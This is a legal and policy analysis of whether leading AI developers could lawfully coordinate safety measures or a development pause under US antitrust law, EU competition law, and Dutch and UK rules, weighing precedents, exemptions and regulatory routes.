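Section 708 of the **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President or a delegated official arrange voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims, including claims by customers, for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August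 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies.

Officials could consider the safety of every American under this law, whether or not they use AI. They could consider people abroad and future people only to the extent that protecting them served US national defence. The government has mainly used the law to increase the supply of something, such as fuel shipments or masks, so an agreement to make less would be an unusual use of it. An administration that talks about companies building barriers to competition is also unlikely to arrange such an agreement.

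In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. This is a fair point about testing and sharing information, but it is much less convincing for an agreement to stop.

Congress could pass a statutory exemption after deciding once that the benefits of certain cooperation outweighed its harms, counting benefits to anyone it chose. Courts would then check only whether a company's conduct fit the exemption. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create such an exemption.

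The wording of an exemption would therefore matter a great deal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them. The Law Reform Institute modeled a 2025 draft AI bill on it, which would protect companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to reduce a risk from the most powerful models. The draft would protect safety talks much more clearly than a pause, because a promise to stop training is neither information nor, in any ordinary sense, assistance. The institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

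If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls such a mandate the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June 2026 that it was imminent. Non-buyers also have the best chance of being heard this way, because they can vote and because a regulator that writes detailed rules would normally add up the benefits to all residents, using the value of a statistical life. The developers could lawfully lobby for such a law together, as long as they didn't agree to slow down in the meantime.

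### Narrow protection or a moat?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that most safety cooperation would survive a lawsuit, but that companies may avoid it because they fear one. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects that worry about regulators may have been one reason. Companies' lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general whom a federal promise does not bind. Felstead therefore wants clear protection for specific kinds of safety work, not a general exemption for an industry that is already concentrated. A pause would need its own narrow mechanism, with conditions to stop developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

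Critics think the leading companies would benefit too much. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She said self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

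A waiver could entrench the leading developers. They could learn in safety talks when their rivals planned to release new models. They could also agree on checks that small developers can't afford. If each model needed $50 million of tests, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. A complete halt would preserve the top company's lead at the time.

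But a limit on capability would let other developers catch up, because the leader would have to wait at the limit. So the critics' argument is strong against a halt or expensive compulsory checks, but weaker against a limit that every developer can reach.

Asking for both regulation and an exemption, which Ferguson finds suspicious, doesn't show much about a company's motives either. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would ask for both, but so would one that sincerely feared a race, because a law takes time and it would want to cooperate with its rivals until one passed.

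The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Felstead and Khan would both like Congress to act, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* don't object to the companies asking for regulation. They disagree about what developers may do until Congress acts. Felstead would require a pause to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Those conditions would catch an agreement that was obviously about profits, but they don't specify who would review a pause or whether the reviewer could take into account people who have never paid for AI.

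## Could EU, Dutch or UK law count it?

European law has no per se rule, so AI developers could argue for an exemption even if they had agreed to stop work altogether. American developers would have to make that argument too, because EU competition law covers conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The Court of Justice confirmed this test in 2017, in a case about the chip maker Intel. A pause that kept new models from millions of European users would meet it.

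In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined cooperation among AI companies, mainly under EU law. They considered, among other proposals, that a company should stop competing with a rival that was close to building very advanced AI and help it instead, as OpenAI had promised in 2018 to do in some circumstances. They concluded that such plans could conflict with competition law, but that companies could reduce the conflict by designing their cooperation carefully. They wrote two years before the Commission explained when collective benefits count, so they could not apply that part of the test.

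Suppose all the leading developers sign the agreement Alaga and Schuett proposed, under which they all pause work on similar models if one model fails a test.

### Would a pause be a restriction by object?

Article 101(1) gives examples of prohibited agreements, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause limits at least three of these.

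The closest ruling is a 2008 Court of Justice judgment on Ireland's main beef processors. They thought their industry had too many slaughterhouses and planned to cut capacity by about a quarter, with the processors that stayed in business compensating those that closed their plants. The Court held that this restricted competition by object. The processors' wish to rescue their industry could matter only when a court considered an exemption. AI developers would have a more sympathetic motive, but under this ruling it too could matter only for an exemption.

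The Commission's 2021 decision against the German carmakers is another bad precedent for a pause. It was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement on technical development, with no agreement on prices or sales, as a cartel. It fined two of the carmakers €875 million in total and spared the third, which had reported the agreement. But it accepted the carmakers' standard filler neck for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, their talks about the fluid's quality and their joint work on software to dose it. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities look much more like the cooperation it accepted than a pause does.

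The developers could still try to raise reasonable doubt about whether the pause is harmful by nature if they can show that its main object is to pursue a sustainability objective. A published test, an outside auditor and a clear end point would help them. A promise that nobody will release anything for a year would look like the beef plan.

Another argument at this stage comes from Wouters, a 2002 case in which the Court allowed the Dutch bar association to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants. An agreement can fall outside Article 101(1) if its restrictions are necessary for a legitimate aim in the public interest and go no further than that aim requires. Firms that win on this argument don't have to show that buyers gain anything.

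The Court considered public safety under this heading in 2014. In Italy, a body with a majority of hauliers' representatives set minimum costs that customers had to cover when paying for road transport. Italy argued that underpaid hauliers would cut corners and endanger road users. The Court accepted that road safety could be a legitimate aim, whereas the US Supreme Court had not accepted safety as a justification in the engineers' case. But it found that nobody had shown how minimum charges would make the roads safer, and that limits on speed and driving hours would do so more directly.

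AI developers could probably offer better evidence. However, the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a breakaway football league, that the Wouters argument is not available for restrictions by object. The argument might protect a rule that models must pass a safety test before release, but a general halt would be too restrictive. UK courts need not follow Court of Justice decisions made since the end of 2020, so a UK judge could be more generous.

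### Is AI safety a form of sustainability?

The Commission's definition of sustainable development refers to the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would damage that ability more than any pollution could. The Commission's examples of sustainability objectives also include human rights and resilient infrastructure, and an agreement to stop AI agents from disabling hospitals and banks could serve both. Another example is innovation, which opponents of a pause would cite. The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude AI safety, although the chapter does not mention it.

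The sustainability label helps less than it may seem to, because every agreement must meet the same four conditions for an exemption. Its main practical advantage is the soft safe harbour. Constantin describes this as the only one the European Commission has written for competitors' standards, but the Commission's chapter on ordinary technical standards sets similar conditions and so in substance provides another. A developer that failed to persuade the Commission that AI safety is a form of sustainability could rely on that chapter instead.

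A common test for dangerous capabilities could satisfy either set of conditions, and some developers want to go in this direction. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that companies could avoid a "race to the bottom" by developing standards alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

A standard that also forbids releasing models that fail the test is harder to fit into the soft safe harbour. The safe harbour allows binding rules for firms that choose to join. But if the rule keeps much better models off the market, customers suffer a significant loss of quality, and the safe harbour then covers the firms only if their combined market share is 20% or less. A pause among firms with so little of the market would achieve almost nothing. And if an authority treated the rule as a limit on output, the agreement would not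 qualify as a sustainability standard.

### Is a lower risk a benefit?

A pause will therefore probably need an exemption. The first condition is that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, and an agreement to stop does not easily fit that description. The developers would answer that methods for controlling AI are technical progress too. The Commission already accepts less pollution as a gain, and avoiding harm by making a model safer is the same sort of gain.

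They would then have to show that the gain is likely. In the GlaxoSmithKline appeal in 2009, the Court of Justice held that an advantage can count if it is sufficiently likely to occur. The advantage of a pause would be a lower risk of catastrophe, so the reduction in risk must be likely, not the catastrophe itself. If a pause works, it reduces the risk even if the catastrophe had only a 1% chance of happening and would never have happened anyway. Authorities already count benefits like this. When the Dutch authority valued the cuts in fine dust from closing coal plants, it was largely valuing small reductions in many people's chance of an early death.

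The developers would have difficulty proving that the pause works, and by how much. Researchers can compare death rates in dusty and clean cities, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes. A pause that starts with a failed test is easier to justify than a general slowdown because the test provides some evidence. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus before the pause, and testers could no longer get that help from it afterwards, the developers could show that they had reduced a specific danger. They would still have to estimate how likely it was that someone would have used the model that way. The burden of proof is on them, so any remaining doubt counts against the exemption.

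### How far do users and beneficiaries overlap?

Most climate agreements fail the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Agreements about AI may meet it more easily, because a large part of the population uses AI.

Indirect users and people who pay nothing for the product count as consumers. Someone with a free chatbot account, or a patient whose hospital uses the model to read scans, goes without a better model during a pause but gains safety from the pause. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025, and many others must have used it indirectly without knowing.

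Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 150 million of the EU's 450 million residents use AI directly, and a delay costs each of them €60 on average. Another 210 million use it only indirectly and lose €10 each. The other 90 million don't use it at all. The delay cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is worth €40 to each person at €4 million per statistical life.

| Whose gains and losses count | People | Gain | Loss | Result |
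|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct users | 150 million | €6.0 billion | €9.0 billion | Fails |
| Direct and indirect users | 360 million | €14.4 billion | €11.1 billion | Passes |
| All residents | 450 million | €18.0 billion | €11.1 billion | Passes |

Greater safety does not fully compensate the users who lose most, but it does compensate users as a group. That is enough for the Commission if all the users are in the same market. An authority might argue that a hospital's software and a personal chatbot belong to different markets. The developers would then have to show that the two groups of users substantially overlap, which is probably the case.

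The overlap is far greater than for cotton. The Commission's warning about benefits that spread across a large section of society also applies less strongly to AI, because AI users are themselves a large section of society.

The developers would have a weaker case if the danger fell mainly on other people. For example, an engineered disease might mostly kill old people, who use AI less than young people do. Benefits to people outside the EU and to future people would count for little or nothing.

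### Can a pause be necessary if some developers stay out?

The third condition is that the restraint must be indispensable, so a pause would have to go beyond what the law already requires. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Constantin notes that much of what Amodei asked for was therefore already required by law in Europe.

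Authorities would also ask why each developer could not pause on its own. Anthropic's answer is that less careful rivals would take the lead. That argument is stronger here than it was for compressed deodorant, because customers can't judge how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, and their safety depends on every developer's models. But shared testing, secure storage of a dangerous model, or a delay before public release might achieve much of the benefit while restricting competition less. The developers would have to explain why they also needed to stop all work on similar models.

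*Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and other European firms rejected Anthropic's calls for a slowdown and accused US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Chinese developers might also stay out of a pause. A pause can still delay a dangerous capability if the outsiders are far behind. But if they are close, they could reach that capability during the pause, and an authority could reasonably conclude that customers were giving up better models for little or nothing.

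Including every firm in the agreement makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because the firms must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. But the European Commission accepts that an agreement may cover a whole industry if the firms compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. Developers who had paused could still compete on the price, speed, privacy and reliability of their existing models.

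The Commission also accepts that firms may eliminate competition for a limited time if this doesn't affect how competition develops afterwards. Its example is an agreement to temporarily limit production of a product containing an unsustainable substance so that a sustainable substitute can be introduced. A pause of a few weeks to fix a dangerous model resembles that. A year is a long time in AI, however, and nobody could promise that competition would resume unchanged after a pause that long. Lagging developers might catch up, which would help competition, or smaller ones might run out of money while they waited.

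Authorities were worried about concentration before anyone proposed a waiver. Bologa (2026) writes in *AI Antitrust* that regulators in Europe and the US are investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry. They are unlikely to accept a plan that lets the two or three largest developers decide when everyone else may release a model.

Considering all four conditions, a short pause that starts when a model fails a test and covers only similar models has a reasonable case for an exemption. A fixed one-year halt has a poor case, mainly because the developers could not show that so much restraint was necessary.

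### Why don't the Dutch and UK exceptions help?

The Dutch authority's policy rule protects agreements that prevent environmental damage. AI developers might invoke it because training fewer models saves electricity, but the waterbed effect would cancel much of the climate benefit, as it did for the coal plants.

ACM wrote the policy rule, so it could add AI safety without a new law. It would need something to replace the environmental standard or policy goal, so that firms did not decide what counts as the public interest. The AI Act is the best candidate because the EU's legislature has already decided in it that systemic risks must be reduced. But the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so ACM could not check whether a pause was an efficient way of meeting a target. Even a well-written exception would offer little protection, because developers sell the same models throughout the EU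 and Article 101 would apply to any useful pause.

The CMA has more freedom because it no longer applies Article 101. To extend its climate exception to AI, it would have to revise its guidance and explain why AI also belongs to its "special category of threat". It could argue that the risk is large enough, but public concern is harder to measure, and the government has no binding commitment on AI risk comparable to net zero. Britain intends to seek international agreement on AI safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The CMA would probably wait at least that long before extending the exception.

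The UK government publishes a value for preventing a death, as it does for a tonne of carbon dioxide. At roughly £2 million per death prevented, cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth £20 a person, or about £1.4 billion across the UK's 69 million residents. But while companies can measure the tonnes of carbon dioxide that an electric van saves, there is no agreed way to measure how much risk a pause removes. The CMA would need an estimate from someone other than the developers, perhaps the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests their models.

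The existing exception would cover some benefits. If the pause cut emissions, the CMA could treat it as a mixed agreement. Cancelling a training run that would have used 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at about 0.12 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would avoid 12,000 tonnes of emissions, worth about £3.5 million at the official value for 2030. The safety benefit to people who don't use AI would be far larger, but the CMA would leave it out.

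### What have officials said?

European leaders have been more sympathetic to slowing AI down than to letting companies arrange a slowdown themselves. On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

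The next day Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, spoke at a conference at Fordham University in New York. Judging from Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, she thought competition itself makes AI less dangerous. She also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In an extract published in the European Commission's *Newsroom*, she said one of her main aims had been to stop big technology companies from using their past dominance to get ahead in AI. A senior US official was more open to the developers' side and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

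Ribera's view is persuasive for some dangers. With several strong developers, no single company controls the technology, users can leave a careless one, and rivals have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. It is much less persuasive for the danger that Amodei and Altman describe, because more competitors would make developers more likely to release models too early for fear of losing the lead.

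Von der Leyen's and Ribera's positions are consistent if lawmakers set the pace. Ribera seems to prefer this, since she told a competition conference in Berlin in March 2026 that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". On that view, an authority could not decide on its own how much users should give up for everyone's safety.

UK competition officials have concentrated on what AI companies sell. In November the CMA (2026) responded to the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, by stating that consumer protection law applies to such products and that companies must not mislead their users. The statement did not address cooperation between developers.

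### Which routes are open?

Constantin observed that when Amodei asked Washington for a waiver in September, nobody had asked Brussels for anything similar. But the developers have several options in Europe.

A **guidance letter** from the Commission is the easiest to get. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* notes that the Commission revived informal guidance that year and reminded companies that they could request it for novel initiatives. AI safety cooperation is certainly novel. The Commission answers only questions that existing law leaves open, and only about real plans, so the developers would first have to agree on the details. A letter could clear joint testing, shared incident reports or a common safety standard. To clear a pause, the Commission would have to explain how to measure a collective benefit, which it has not yet done even for clean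 air. A letter would not bind a national court if a customer sued.

In April 2020 the Commission gave similar assurance to makers of generic medicines, who wanted to coordinate production for hospitals treating Covid-19 patients. Like the American drug companies' antibody plan, theirs was meant to increase supply.

A **finding of inapplicability** under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 would be much stronger, because national courts could not contradict it. The EU's legislators meant this power for new types of agreement that earlier cases had not settled, and an AI pause fits that description well. The Commission never used the power in the regulation's first twenty years. Firms can't apply for a finding, unless the current revision of the regulation changes that.

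Before adopting such a finding, the Commission would have to publish a summary of its plan and give interested third parties at least a month to comment. Mistral or a consumer group could object, and people who had never used AI could write in to support the pause. Third parties would have no comparable opportunity in a private lawsuit between a developer and its customers.

The developers could also agree to obey **a binding treaty or law** that governments had failed to enforce, but no treaty contains a suitable ban yet. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires governments to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not specify when a developer must stop training a model. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks, which would help only if it contained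 precise and binding prohibitions.

The AI Act offers a better way to achieve a pause, without any agreement between rivals. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding, so it could obtain similar commitments from each leading developer separately. Because the Commission would look at risk to the EU as a whole, it would automatically consider residents who never use AI. But the power covers only models on the European market, so the Commission could not easily stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas. The developers also could not safely settle among themselves what each would offer.

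**A statutory presumption** would deal directly with the fair share condition. Under Austria's 2021 amendment to its Cartel Act, consumers are deemed to receive a fair share if the gains from an agreement contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The firms don't have to calculate what their buyers get back, but they still have to meet the other three conditions. Austria's parliament could extend the presumption to AI safety with a short amendment. That would help only with agreements that do not affect trade between member states, and a pause by the leading AI developers would affect trade throughout the EU.

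An equivalent presumption in EU law would have to come from the Council, which can adopt rules under Article 103 of the Treaty on how to apply Article 101(3). The Council cannot change the Treaty, and the Court of Justice might strike down a presumption that consumers had a fair share when they had received nothing. The EU had more freedom when it allowed French winemakers and others to agree on sustainability prices, because Article 42 lets it decide how far the competition rules apply to farming, but the Treaty has no equivalent article for AI.

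The UK government can act without new legislation by Parliament. Under the Competition Act 1998, a minister can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 ministers used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies and ferry companies coordinate crossings to the Isle of Wight during the pandemic. Once an agreement is excluded, customers can't sue under the prohibition. A minister could consider the safety of people who never use AI, and even of people not yet born, without working out any buyer's share of the benefits. But the order would not bind the Commission or an American court, so the same pause would also have to be lawful under EU and US law.
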